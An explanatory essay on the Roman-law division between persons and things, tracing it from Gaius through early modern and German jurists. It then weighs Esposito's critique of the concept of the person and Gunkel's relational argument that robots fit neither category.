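# The Roman-law division between persons and things, and the argument over robot rights

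## What did Roman law mean by persons and things?

The division between persons and things is one of the basic classifications of Western private law. On the usual modern understanding, persons can hold rights and duties, while things are what persons own, use and sell. Calderai (2024) remarks that every law student learns to treat the two categories as mutually exclusive. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might some day have the status of "electronic persons". Pelloso (2023), in *Domination and Submission*, observes that many people respond to the prospect of autonomous machines by insisting that law cannot do without the division. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, looks to Roman law because it treated a slave as both a person and a thing, which may be a useful precedent for machines that act on an owner's behalf. Both arguments depend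 on what "persons" and "things" meant as headings in a Roman textbook from around 161 CE.

### Gaius and his three headings

In his textbook, the *Institutes*, the jurist Gaius writes that all the law the Romans use "has reference either to persons, to things, or to actions" (book 1, paragraph 8, in *The Four Commentaries of Gaius on the Institutes of the Civil Law*, translated 1932). Actions are, roughly, lawsuits and other ways of enforcing a claim. In the next paragraph, he gives the main division within the law of persons: "all men are either free or slaves".

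Gaius was writing for students, and he organised the course under the three headings. An outline by the Ames Foundation, a legal-history foundation at Harvard Law School, shows that almost all of Book 1 covers persons, Books 2 and 3 cover things, and Book 4 covers actions. Edward Poste's edition of Gaius, *Institutes of Roman Law* (1904), dates the first book and part of the second to the reign of Antoninus Pius, who died in 161, and the completed work probably to the reign of his successor, Marcus Aurelius.

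The scheme survived because later lawmakers reused Gaius's book, but for more than a thousand years jurists did very little with its headings. An abridgement of the book went into a law code of the Visigothic kingdom in 506. In 533 the emperor Justinian issued an official textbook, also called the *Institutes*. According to the preface to *The Institutes of Justinian*, its compilers drew "in particular from the commentaries of our Gaius". *The Distinction Between Persons & Things* (Trahan, 2008) reports that Justinian repeated the sentence about persons, things and actions word for word, and that the medieval English treatise known as Bracton copied it again without explaining it. The *Siete Partidas*, a Spanish law compilation of the thirteenth century, refers to persons and things but never contrasts them.

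Gaius defines neither "person" nor "thing". Trahan finds no criterion in the *Institutes* for telling one from the other, and concludes that Gaius thought the difference self-evident. Kurki, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, reads the headings as a practical way of arranging rules, not as a claim that reality has three parts. The contents of Book 1 support this reading. Under "persons" Gaius explains who is free, which freed slaves become citizens, who lives under a father's power and how they get out of it. Stagl (2016), in *Domani l'impersonale sarà il genere umano?*, says that the word *persona* picked out groups with reduced legal capacity, including slaves, freedmen, children under a father's power and wives under a husband's. This use fits the word's older sense of a mask or a role, which Pelloso puts at the root of the modern legal person. The law of persons described positions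 that human beings could occupy in Roman society and move between.

### One slave under several headings

Gaius classes slaves as persons, because his law of persons begins by dividing all human beings into free and slave. He also lists slaves among the persons who are subject to somebody else's authority. He writes that a master has the power of life and death over slaves and owns whatever they acquire, but adds that Antoninus had restricted the master's power. A master who killed a slave without good reason was as liable as someone who killed another man's slave, and the emperor had ordered intolerably cruel masters to sell their slaves.

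In Book 2, Gaius also classes slaves as things, and he does not treat this as a contradiction. He separates tangible from intangible things, and his examples of tangible things, as Kurki quotes them, are "land, a slave, clothing, gold, silver, and innumerable others".

The rules on transfer also blurred the line between persons and things. An owner conveyed a slave through a ceremony called mancipation. Five adult citizens stood as witnesses, and a sixth man held a bronze balance. The buyer took hold of the slave, declared that the slave was his under Roman law, struck the balance with a piece of bronze and handed the bronze over as the price. Gaius reports at 1.120 that Romans conveyed "both slaves and free persons" this way, along with oxen, horses, mules, asses and Italian land. The free persons included sons and daughters in their father's power.

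Gaius calls mancipation a kind of fictitious sale, and says that fathers generally used it to release children from their authority. An old rule released a son from his father's authority once his father had sold him three times, so a father who wanted to emancipate his son sold him to a cooperative friend, who freed him, and then repeated the procedure. The ceremony is therefore poor evidence that Romans thought of their sons as merchandise, but it does show that one Roman could formally convey a free person to another.

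Slavery did not have to be permanent. According to Gaius's Institutes 1.17, a slave over thirty became a Roman citizen if his master had full title and freed him by one of the formal procedures, though only his legal status had changed. Even before a slave was freed, the jurists did not treat him as property in every respect. Deibel gives the example of usufruct, a right to use someone else's property and keep what it produces. A person with a usufruct over a flock could keep the lambs, but a person with a usufruct over a slave woman had no claim to her child.

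### What else counted as a thing

"Thing" was an equally loose heading. In Poste's translation of Gaius's second book, the main division of things is between those under divine law, such as objects consecrated to the gods, and those under human law. The category therefore includes much that nobody could own. It also includes intangible things, such as inheritances, obligations and, in Kurki's quotation of paragraph 2.14, the right to let rainwater fall on a neighbour's roof. The outline in the Ames Foundation's *Things (res)* assigns well over half of Book 3 to the making and ending of obligations. A modern lawyer would call these intangible things rights and duties. Since a good part of the class consists of rights, it is hard to read *res* in Gaius as the class of whatever cannot have rights.

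Deibel finds the same looseness in the grammar. Latin has two common words for "or": *aut* usually marks alternatives that exclude each other, while *vel* leaves the choice open. Gaius joins persons, things and actions with *vel*, but in the next paragraph he uses *aut* to divide human beings into free and slave, which strengthens the point. Roman writers did not observe the difference strictly, so the choice of conjunction is not enough to establish the point by itself, but it is consistent with how the slave is treated.

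It is also doubtful whether Roman lawyers shared the scheme. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German scholar of Roman law in the nineteenth century, wrote that no historical fact supported the common belief that the jurists had an ancient custom of sorting rules under these headings. In the same passage, which Trahan quotes, he concluded that the division was best regarded as Gaius's own idea. Its later authority owes a great deal to Justinian's choice of Gaius as a model.

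One Latin maxim seems to contradict all this: *servus non habet personam*, "a slave has no persona". Deibel attributes it to the Romans, citing Gaius 2.86, but that paragraph is part of a long discussion of how people acquire individual items of property, and Kurki states that the *Institutes* nowhere deny that slaves are persons. The wording appears much later. Bersani (2024), in *Persona, Homo, Res*, quotes the French jurist François Hotman, who wrote in 1588 that slaves have no persona but borrow one from their master, and Petrus Faber, who wrote in 1590 that a slave has none in civil law. Faber cited an ancient authority, the Greek paraphrase of Justinian's *Institutes* by Theophilus, which describes the slave as *aprosopos*, "without a persona". The idea can therefore be traced to the sixth century, some four hundred years after Gaius. Justinian's *Digest*, a collection of extracts from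 earlier jurists, contains support for both sides. One extract says that slaves count as nobody in civil law, though not in natural law, under which all human beings are equal. Another refers to "the person of a slave" but denies that it can bear an obligation.

### How the headings became an exclusive pair

Jurists developed the sharp opposition between persons and things in stages between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Renaissance scholars wanted to turn Justinian's texts into a system, which required definitions. In 1589, Hugues Doneau tied the word *persona* to three statuses that Roman law recognised: freedom, citizenship and membership of a family. A year later, Hermann Vultejus defined a person as a human being with civil standing, and in 1613 he concluded that a slave is a human being but not a person. According to Kurki, he was apparently the first to say so. Hotman's remark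 of 1588 comes close, although he allowed that people sometimes also used "person" in a general sense.

In the seventeenth century the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius connected persons to things through rights, which Gaius had not done. He defined persons as those who "have rights to things", and a thing as whatever is "external to man and in any way useful to man". Trahan explains that Grotius counted even a person's own body, life, honour and reputation as external, and had to add that nobody could give these things away. Trahan also argues that defining persons by their rights made it possible to separate being a person from being human. That may credit Grotius with too much, since Kurki points out that the Dutch original has *menschen*, human beings, where the English translation has "persons".

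The third heading, actions, dropped out at about this time. Once lawyers thought of a right as something a person has, and of a lawsuit as merely the means of enforcing it, actions no longer seemed to belong with persons and things. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz was among the last to include them. He defined a person as the subject of a right, a thing as its object and an action as its cause. Kurki notes that this system had exceptions. A horse, though a thing, could receive a bridle under a will, and a family member in another's power, though a person, could be the object of a right.

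Johann Gottlieb Heinecke, known as Heineccius, stated the division between persons and things most compactly, in a textbook of 1725. As Bersani sets out the argument, Heineccius defined a human being as anyone with a rational mind in a human body, and a person as a human being considered as having some status. Civil status consists of freedom, citizenship and family. He therefore held it a "most certain axiom" that whoever has no status is, in Roman law, a thing and not a person. A slave has none of the three and so is a thing. Heineccius added that under natural law the slave is a person too, an exception that people who quote the axiom tend to leave out.

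Jurists drew a sharper line between persons and things than their sources did. Bersani attributes this to serfdom and colonial slavery, whereas the philosopher Roberto Esposito traces the hierarchy to Rome itself. German serfs could marry, make contracts and write wills, yet lords could sell them with the land. Jurists who wanted to say that serfs were still persons contrasted them with Roman slaves. In the colonies, the Roman category of slave was applied to living people. A Dutch instruction of 1636 applied the Roman law of slavery to the conquered parts of Brazil, and the French edict of 1685 known as the *Code Noir* classed slaves as movable property. The French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier wrote in the eighteenth century that Roman slaves had been regarded as things rather than persons, and that France had slaves of this sort in its colonies.

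Bersani's evidence is a long series of treatises that group serfs, Roman slaves and persons under one title. The causal claim is an inference from that pattern, though a reasonable one. The treatises also show that writers did not have to reach this result from the sources. The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina held that a slave, acting as a human being, could make a contract with his master, and that many slaves bought their freedom with their own money. Arnold Vinnius, commenting on Justinian in 1642, still wrote that one may consider a slave both as a thing for sale and as a person.

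Immanuel Kant, who knew and admired Roman law, brought the division between persons and things into moral philosophy. He held that persons have dignity, while things have only a price. One may use a thing purely as a means, but must always treat the humanity in a person as an end as well. Gaius had used the two headings without ranking them by worth. Kant's ranking could be used against slavery as readily as for it, because a human being who is a person by nature cannot also be a thing. The Austrian civil code of 1811 declared that every human being has inborn rights, evident to reason, "and is therefore to be regarded as a person", and it prohibited slavery and serfdom in the next sentence. Its chief drafter, Franz von Zeiller, explained in his commentary that nobody may use a person, like a thing, as a means to other people's ends. The law still kept Heineccius's strict opposition between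 persons and things, but it now classed every human being as a person.

### From human beings to subjects of rights

German jurists of the early nineteenth century completed the change by defining a person solely in terms of rights. For Anton Thibaut, a person is "whatever in any respect is regarded as the subject of a right", and a thing is "whatever is opposed to person". Under these definitions, nothing can be both a person and a thing, and anything that is not a person is a thing. Savigny built on the same notion of legal capacity, the ability to hold rights, and Kurki credits him with introducing *Rechtssubjekt*, "subject of rights", as a synonym for "legal person".

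Trahan describes this change as a reversal. Lawyers used to infer that someone could hold rights from the fact that they were a person, but now they call something a person because it can hold rights. This newer definition doesn't mention human beings. If a legal system allows an association to own a building, owe money and sue, the association meets the definition as fully as its members do.

Roman jurists had sometimes treated associations, and estates awaiting an heir, as persons by analogy. The nineteenth-century theory made such bodies a standard category of person. Gustav Hugo distinguished physical from juristic persons, and Savigny described juridical persons as fictitious beings to which the law artificially extends a capacity that individuals already have. Lawyers today draw a similar distinction. A natural person is a human being, who counts as a person by birth. "Legal person"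 is the wider term for anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, including a company.

Savigny accepted the reversal only in part. He wrote that every individual human being, and only the individual human being, has legal capacity, so for people, at least, capacity still followed from what they are. The twentieth-century legal philosopher Hans Kelsen dropped even that link. He held that a person is nothing apart from a bundle of rights and duties, just as a tree is nothing apart from its trunk, branches and blossoms. The Belgian jurist Jean Dabin objected, as Trahan reports, that a right is a relation and a relation needs beings who exist before it. Dabin would have kept "person" for beings with a rational nature and purposes of their own, and used "subject" for the rest. If Kelsen is right, a legislature can make a person of anything to which it can attach rights and duties,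 whereas on Dabin's view it can create subjects but not persons.

The meaning of "thing" never became as settled as that of "person". Thibaut defined it as everything that is not a person, which would include numbers and ideas. Georg Friedrich Puchta, another German jurist of the period, limited the word to physical objects, as does the German Civil Code. Since 1990 that code has stated that animals are not things, but it applies the rules about things to them unless another rule provides otherwise. Kurki argues that the most useful legal meaning of "thing" is property, and under that definition something can be both a person and a thing, or neither. A medieval outlaw was neither, because he was not a person in law and nobody owned him. A company is both, because its customers can sue it as a person and its shareholders can sell it as property.

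## What does Esposito argue, and does his history hold?

The Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito argues that Roman law set persons over things, that this division has organised Western law and thought ever since, and that it has damaged both persons and things. He makes this argument in *Le persone e le cose* (2014), a short book in three parts, on persons, things and bodies, which was published in English as *Persons and Things* in 2015. He restated it briefly in an Italian article, *L'Impersonale tra persone e cose* (2016).

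### How the person divides people

Esposito begins with the sentence in which Gaius lists persons, things and actions. He reads it as both an opposition and a ranking: persons may own, use or destroy things, while things exist to serve persons. He argues that the two sides are less separate than they look, because what people own shapes their power over one another. In Rome, Esposito writes, some human beings qualified as persons by possessing things. A man with an estate belonged to the *patres*, the heads of families, who had power over slaves, children, wives and debtors. Someone who owned nothing could become a thing in another person's hands. His examples include the slave, whom Romans described as a tool with a voice, and the insolvent debtor of early Roman law, whose creditor could do as he liked with the debtor's body, even after the debtor died.

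Esposito thinks people could become things in this way because Roman law kept the legal person apart from the living human being. The older sense of "person" as a mask suits his reading, since an actor can take a mask off. Vatter and de Leeuw (2019), in *Human Rights, Legal Personhood and the Impersonality of Embodied Life*, quote his claim from the earlier book *Third Person* that in Roman law "no human being was a person by nature". On his account, people entered life from the world of things, and the law could always return them to it. Esposito also finds a scale of partial persons between the full person and the slave.

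Esposito calls the person a *dispositif*, a term he takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A dispositif is an arrangement of concepts and institutions that produces the divisions it seems only to describe. A rule about who counts as a person, for instance, creates a class of people who don't count as persons, though it may look like a description of society.

Esposito goes further and argues that a legal system cannot include some people as persons without excluding others. If every human being had a right, he says, it would simply be a fact, and nobody would see it as a right any more. This step is weak. The right not to be assaulted has legal force because people commit assaults, and it would keep that force even if everyone had it. Esposito's historical examples of "semi-persons", "non-persons" and, under the Nazis, "anti-persons" show that governments have repeatedly excluded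 people, but not that a concept of the person has to exclude anyone.

### From master and slave to mind and body

Esposito argues that Christianity moved the Roman division between persons and things inside the individual. Theologians taught that Christ was one person with a divine and a human nature, and that in every human being the soul should govern the body. The soul took the place of the person, and the body that of the thing. In *The dispositif of the person* (2012), Esposito describes the result as a way of arranging the relation between the human and the animal in each of us.

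Esposito finds the same structure in modern philosophy. Vendramin's *Roberto Esposito* (2017), a sympathetic reconstruction, cites John Locke and John Stuart Mill, for whom individuals own their bodies. Its contemporary examples are the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Hugo Engelhardt, who hold that some living beings are persons and others are not. Esposito objects that such views leave disabled newborns and terminally ill patients at the disposal of people who count as full persons.

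Esposito extends the criticism to human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who helped to shape its ideas, wrote that he was an individual through matter and a person through spirit. Esposito concludes that human rights fail because of the concept of the person. Vendramin acknowledges more ordinary explanations. States don't write the rights into their own law or pay for them, and international bodies cannot enforce them. Vendramin treats these as side issues, but they are rival explanations of the same failure, so we need a reason to prefer Esposito's.

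### How things lost their value

The second part of the argument concerns things. Esposito says that *res* originally meant a matter of common concern, which people discussed in an assembly or a lawsuit. Medieval philosophers replaced it with *ens*, "a being", a word so general that it had lost any particular character. The next term was *obiectum*, "object", which the Germans translated as *Gegenstand*, something that stands opposite a subject and is there to be used. Once things had become objects, they could become commodities. Two commodities with the same price are interchangeable, so their particular qualities stop mattering.

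Following Karl Marx, Esposito observes that workers sell their labour on the same market and by the same measure as other goods. He takes from Martin Heidegger the idea that a commodity eventually becomes a mere resource that another can replace. People who think they control this system become replaceable parts of it too. This may well be right as a criticism of markets, but it is based on wage labour and exchange and depends little on Gaius's division between persons and things.

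Esposito also claims that the line between persons and things is now breaking down, with some persons treated as things and some things taking on personal features. His examples of persons treated as things are migrants whom smugglers throw into the Mediterranean to lighten a boat, and the return of debtors' prisons in several countries. He says less about things that take on personal features, and his examples are mostly mixtures of the human and the artificial.

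### The body as a way out

Esposito's remedy starts from the human body, which he regards as neither a person nor a thing. He takes part of the idea from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who studied societies in which gifts were thought to have a spirit. In the ritual Esposito describes, a gift passes to a third party, who replaces it with something similar but not identical before anything goes back to the giver. The exchange so never becomes a trade of equivalents, and it involves the wider community. The body is the medium through which the gifts circulate, so it joins persons and things.

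Esposito also draws on three other thinkers. Baruch Spinoza held that mind and body are one, which leaves no separate mind to rule the body as a thing. He also held that each thing has worth as the particular thing it is. Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, argued that technical objects embody the intelligence that went into making them. Esposito adds that people who use such objects leave traces of their own minds and bodies on them. Bruno Latour proposed a "parliament of things" and argued that the modern world is full of hybrids of subject and object.

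The legal consequences are less clear. In *The person and human life* (2011), Esposito suggests that rights should belong to bodies instead of persons. In the 2016 article he favours common use over exclusive possession, though he doesn't expect to escape ownership altogether. He also wants a kind of "personification" of things, which means valuing each one for what it is. He presents all this as a change of perspective that philosophy can attempt without taking over the work of politics and law.

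His remarks on technology are similarly general. Esposito mentions computers, medical prostheses and biotechnologies, and says that human beings have always been technological animals. He warns against both fearing and worshipping technology, and borrows the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's contrast between techniques that dominate nature and techniques that imitate it. He does not discuss robots or artificial intelligence in these remarks, and he proposes no legal status for machines. The philosopher David Gunkel later extended Esposito's argument to robots, which is not simple because Esposito's third term is the living human body, and a robot does not have one.

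### Did *persona* exclude the slave?

Much of this depends on Esposito's history of Rome, which specialists in Roman law have attacked. Stagl, a professor of Roman law, replies that the word *persona* came to cover every human being. He traces the change to the Stoic philosopher Panaetius, whose ideas reached Rome through Cicero. In *On Duties*, Cicero wrote that nature gives each of us more than one persona, and that everyone shares the first, which is reason. Stagl finds the same idea in the law. Justinian's *Institutes* set the penalty for a thief caught in the act at four times the value of the goods, and applied it to "the persona of a slave" as well as to that of a free man. Under older law, Stagl says, the slave's master would have punished him or handed him over to the victim. The later rule recognised the slave in law by making him punishable like anyone else.

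Stagl and Esposito agree that Roman legal language often used *homo*, "human being", to mean a slave. Esposito concludes that someone could be human without being a person. Stagl thinks that because *homo* had acquired this servile sense, the jurists needed another word for human beings in general and chose *persona*. Stagl's reading fits Gaius better, since Gaius puts slaves under the law of persons.

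Stagl also claims that the word *persona* gave every human being a minimum of protection, in the form of a claim to equality and freedom. This is harder to accept, because liability to punishment is a burden and the thief was still a slave. Stagl concedes that the system of statuses remained in force and kept *persona* from meaning the individual regardless of rank. The protections he lists, such as penalties for castrating a slave, came from particular imperial laws and did not depend on the word.

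Stagl's two other objections are stronger. Roman jurists cannot have invented the mastery of persons over things, because property is older than Rome. Even hunters and gatherers had to keep food for later. Roman law also protected the body, though Stagl takes Esposito to assume that it ignored it. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code, set a penalty of 300 for breaking a free person's bone and 150 for breaking a slave's. Esposito could still use that example, since the law protected both bodies but halved the penalty when the injured person was a slave.

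Pelloso says the contrast between *homo* and *persona* "makes no sense in Rome". He compares slaves with sons. A son in his father's power was a free citizen, yet in private law he had no more capacity to own property than a slave did. Only the slave, however, was also a thing. This counts against Esposito's claim that possession of things made someone a person, because a son who owned nothing was still not a thing. Something other than ownership must have distinguished him from the slave.

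### Persona as a legal technique

In *The Law of Persons Today*, Mussawir and Parsley (2017) describe the Roman persona as a technique that jurists developed mainly to manage estates and inheritance. They think modern readers go wrong by expecting it to be a theory of what human beings are. One of their examples, from the French legal historian Yan Thomas, involves a slave with two joint owners, A and B. The slave makes a promise to a second slave, who belongs to B alone. Because slaves acted for their masters, B seems to have made a promise to himself, which would be void. The jurists found two personae in the one man, "slave of A" and "slave of B", and held that only the first had promised, so A owed the debt. A persona could also exist without a living human being, as with an estate awaiting its heir.

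The word "person" came to describe someone's inner nature later, under Christian influence. In the sixth century Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, and medieval theologians built on that definition. Mussawir and Parsley warn against reading it back into Roman law, where it makes the slave, who was both person and property, look like a contradiction. They see the opposite problem from Esposito, that modern law ties the legal person too closely to the living human being. In most countries where the question has come up, a child born disabled after medical negligence cannot sue on the ground that, without the negligence, the pregnancy would have ended in abortion. The courts will not separate the legal claimant from the living child, whose existence depends on the negligence. Roman jurists had a looser idea of a persona and might have found it easy to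 separate the two.

Their evidence shows that Gaius was not classifying what exists. But a neutral legal technique can serve an unequal society. In the case of the two masters, the jurists carefully worked out which owner was bound by the promise, while the enslaved man who made it had no stake in the answer.

### Effects and intentions

Esposito says that the concept of the person separates and excludes whatever its users intend, so the historians' evidence about the jurists' aims cannot settle the matter. Vatter and de Leeuw make this point against Mussawir and Parsley. They argue that if a persona is defined without regard to the living individual, lawyers can use the gap between the two to leave that individual without any legal standing. They compare the stateless people of the twentieth century, who, in Hannah Arendt's account, lost their supposedly universal rights when they lost the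 protection of any political community. Evidence that the concept sometimes protected people does not refute Esposito either, because his thesis, as Franck (2025) explains in *La persona como 'dispositivo' y la primacía de lo impersonal*, is that the person protects and constrains human life at the same time.

The reply works only for claims about effects, but several of Esposito's claims are about the content of Roman law, which classed slaves as persons. The word *persona* was also less important than he suggests. Di Pietro (2023), in *The Concept of Person in Roman Law*, finds that it is rare in the Roman legal sources, which makes it a poor candidate for the device that sorted a whole society. The distinction between free and slave, together with the power of fathers and masters, is a much better candidate.

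Esposito's claim about the effects of the legal division also needs evidence that the division caused them. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, whose work Vatter and de Leeuw discuss, holds that enslavement begins by cutting people off from their kin and community, and that they can become property because they have already lost their place among others. Esposito reverses this order and puts the lack of property first. If Patterson is right, the legal category of thing recorded a domination that already existed, though the category may have helped to sustain it.

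### What survives of the continuity

The claim that one exclusive division has applied since Roman times is therefore false. Esposito's description fits Gaius far less well than it fits Heineccius and the lawyers of colonial slavery, who did use the distinction between human being and person much as he says.

The separation between a human being and a legal person does go back to Rome, and this is the best-supported part of Esposito's history. Roman jurists could give one man two personae, and modern legislators can give one to a company. But the separation doesn't determine how lawyers will use it, and the drafters of the Austrian code used the same concept against slavery.

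Esposito's critic Stagl supplies a second line of continuity. He admits that a concept of the person founded on reason may exclude human beings who lack it, and he names embryos and disabled people. He calls this the essential reproach against the concept. By his account, the link with reason came into Roman law from Panaetius and Cicero. So one of the exclusions that most worry Esposito may have a Roman source, but in the Stoic idea of what human beings share rather than in the division between persons and things.

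Even this does not make exclusion inevitable. Vatter and de Leeuw accept much of Esposito's criticism but want to rebuild legal personhood instead of abandoning it. They draw on the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who treated human beings as embodied and never fully knowable, and argue that this view of the person need not turn the body into a possession.

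## How does Gunkel argue that robots break the division?

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, argues that robots fit neither side of the division between persons and things, and that the division itself is at fault. He developed the argument over three books. *The Machine Question* (2012) asked whether a machine could be a moral agent, which can do right or wrong, or a moral patient, which can be wronged. *Robot Rights* (2018) dealt with rights, and *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) dealt with the categories of person and thing.

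### Can robots have rights, and should they?

*Robot Rights* separates two easily confused questions, whether robots can have rights and whether they should. The first seems to depend on what robots are, while the second depends on what people ought to do. Each can be answered yes or no, which gives four positions, and Gunkel sorts the existing literature among them. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, sets out the scheme as a table before criticising it.

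The philosopher John Searle appears among those who think robots neither can nor should have rights, because they are only tools. Nick Bostrom is among those who think robots both can and should have rights, because a robot with the relevant properties would deserve them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people could give robots rights but should keep them as servants. The robot ethicist Kate Darling thinks robots cannot have rights but should. Müller says this combination looks contradictory. It makes sense if the point is to protect people, since someone who abuses a lifelike machine may also harm themselves.

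Gunkel accepts none of the four. He rejects the idea that we can first establish what a robot is and then work out how to treat it. The philosopher David Hume famously warned that a statement about what is the case does not by itself imply a statement about what ought to be. Gunkel reverses the order and says that we derive the "is" from the "ought". We decide how to treat something, and our view of what it is follows from that decision. He is mainly arguing against people who argue about properties. His objection applies less to Darling, who already separates the question of protecting robots from the question of what they are like inside.

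The usual argument against robot rights is that robots fail the requirements for rights and therefore have none. Müller points out that someone who denies that rights depend on such requirements has not shown that robots have rights, and can at most ask the critics for a better reason. Gunkel also needs a positive account, and he gives most of it in the later book.

### From rights to persons and things

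*Person, Thing, Robot* treats the dispute over robot rights as part of an older dispute about persons and things. Shimizu (2025), in *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Is a robot a person, a thing or something else?"), follows the book chapter by chapter. Gunkel traces the division to Gaius, takes its exclusive form from Kant, and uses Esposito's claim that it puts persons in command of things. The problems with Esposito's history therefore weaken Gunkel's claim that the division has ruled Western thought since Rome. They weaken the rest of his argument less, because it requires only that people now treat the division as exclusive.

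Gunkel begins with signs that robots already unsettle the division between persons and things. People thank voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and a Pennsylvania law that took effect in 2020 classes self-driving delivery robots as pedestrians. These examples show that people don't always treat machines like other equipment. But the Pennsylvania law is weak evidence about robots' status, because a legislature can let a machine use the pavement without supposing that anyone could wrong it.

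He then gives three reasons for questioning the division itself. First, people have used it to exclude women, slaves and animals, and later generations have judged many of those exclusions unjust. Second, the debate about robots is deadlocked. Critics say that robots are things, advocates say that they are or could become persons, and each side has plausible arguments that the other cannot defeat. Gunkel compares this to the quarrel between rationalists and empiricists, which Kant tried to end by changing an assumption that both sides shared. Third, the division has a Western bias. Other cultures classify beings differently, and Gunkel cites the Lakota, an Indigenous people of North America, as an example.

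The argument from past exclusions has the same weakness as Esposito's claim that the concept of the person must always exclude someone. Past exclusions give us good reason to distrust confident claims about who is not a person, but not to give up a category that the Austrian code of 1811 used against slavery. The deadlock matters more to Gunkel's case, because he thinks it will persist however carefully people apply the existing terms.

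### One argument and three problems

Gunkel finds the same pattern of reasoning on both sides of the debate. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, call it the "properties approach", a label that Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, introduced in 2012. Applied to persons, it runs as follows:

1. Having quality Q makes something a person.
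2. Entity E has quality Q.
3. Therefore E is a person.

Advocates need Q to be sufficient for being a person, while critics, who want to show that robots are not persons, need it to be necessary. Someone could accept either claim without the other. Gunkel thinks both sides face three problems, which he calls determination, detection and decision. Consciousness, probably the most popular candidate for Q, illustrates all three.

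Determination is the problem of saying what Q is. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflective self-awareness. Other philosophers care most about sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. "Consciousness" could refer to either, and an animal might well feel pain without reflecting on itself. If self-awareness is necessary, newborn babies and people in comas seem not to be persons, which few people would accept.

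Even if everyone agreed that Q is felt experience, they would still have to detect it, and nobody can observe another being's experience directly. Müller quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a scientist who opens your skull while you are tasting chocolate and examines your brain, but does not find the taste. We infer what other people feel from their behaviour and their physical make-up. This inference is less reliable for a robot, because its body is very different from ours and its makers may have designed its behaviour to convince us that it feels. Müller accepts that science has no proper test for this kind of consciousness.

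Without a test, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that even a high probability of sentience can give an AI system moral status. People still have to choose the threshold, and a company that sells the system may prefer a different one than its users do. Gunkel therefore treats the line between persons and things as partly a product of power, and asks who drew it and on whose behalf.

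Gunkel argues that the debate over legal personhood for robots is also deadlocked, even though a legislature can grant that status without looking for consciousness, as it does for companies. The arguments depend on conflicting forecasts of what would happen if robots became legal persons.

### Heidegger, Levinas and the capital T

Gunkel presents his alternative in the last of the book's seven chapters. He uses deconstruction, a method that the French philosopher Jacques Derrida developed for questioning pairs of opposed terms. It involves showing how one term came to rank above the other, and then looking for something that doesn't fit the pair. Gunkel applies this method to the pair of person and thing, and argues that the robot doesn't fit it.

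Gunkel takes his account of things from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter using a hammer normally treats it as something for driving nails and doesn't study it. Heidegger calls the hammer in use "ready-to-hand". If the carpenter stops to examine it, the hammer becomes an object with a weight and a shape, which Heidegger calls "present-at-hand". Gunkel argues that in both cases the hammer appears only in relation to a human subject, who uses it or describes it, so what we call a thing is already something that people have made into a tool or an object. He writes "Thing" with a capital T for whatever exists before people do this to it. He calls the Thing "a monstrous excrescence" that escapes the existing categories, and his clearest example is the robot.

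This is a plausible account of how people encounter tools, but it does not show that a hammer has any moral standing once we stop thinking of it as a tool. For that, Gunkel needs ethics, and he turns to Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what exists. For Levinas, another person's face makes a demand on me before I know anything about that person's nature, and I have to respond. Levinas had human beings in mind, but Gunkel extends the idea to animals and machines. He concludes that how we treat a thing comes first and settles what it is.

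Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call this the relational approach. On this view, a being's moral standing arises from how we relate to it, and we don't first have to prove that it has some inner property. Coeckelbergh had proposed something similar in *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010) to get around the problem of detection. He argued that we cannot be certain what a robot is really like, but we do experience its features as they appear to us within a particular relationship and a wider society. He has since put more weight on language. In his view, calling an AI system "just a machine" helps give it that status.

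Gunkel supports the approach with non-Western examples. Cree speakers distinguish animate from inanimate, but neither ranks above the other and the line can move with the situation. The Cree idea of *wahkohtowin*, or kinship, places every being within a network of relations. In the African tradition of Ubuntu, people become full persons through their relations with others rather than by birth. Gunkel also draws on *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), in which Lewis, Arista and colleagues use Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota knowledge to ask how Indigenous people might fit cyberspace and its intelligent machines into their understanding of their own territory.

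These examples are good evidence that the Western ranking is not universal. They are less useful against having a category of persons, since Ubuntu keeps the category and changes how someone enters it. They also don't show how people in these cultures treat actual robots. Shimizu warns against the popular idea that the Japanese accept robots easily because their culture is animist, and wants empirical evidence for such claims.

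### Does anything go?

Critics most often accuse the relational approach of relativism. Müller gives the example of his own pencils, which he likes and feels a responsibility to treat with care. He argues that if feeling responsible for something gives it moral status, then his pencils have moral status, which is close to absurd. The same problem arises if a whole society worships pencils. Its members could ask outsiders to respect their customs, but not to agree that pencils can be wronged. Müller adds that the approach leaves no room for error or moral progress. Kęstutis Mosakas, another defender of the properties approach, has a similar worry about losing any objective standard.

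Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that relativism need not mean a lack of standards. They quote the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, who takes it to mean that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They also appeal to Charles Ess's "ethical pluralism", in which cultures share norms but interpret them differently. Coeckelbergh adds that once a community has established moral status, it is a social fact that no individual can change at will.

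The last reply deals with the lone pencil-lover but not with the society of pencil-worshippers. It also makes it harder to explain the injustice of slavery, one of Gunkel's own examples. Treating slaves as property was a stable social fact in slaveholding societies, and if treatment settles what someone is, it is hard to say what the slaveholders got wrong. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise exclusion and abuse, and say that their approach allows it, but they need a standard for judging relations that doesn't come from the relations themselves. Ess's shared norms might provide one, but the criticism would then rest on those norms rather than on the relations.

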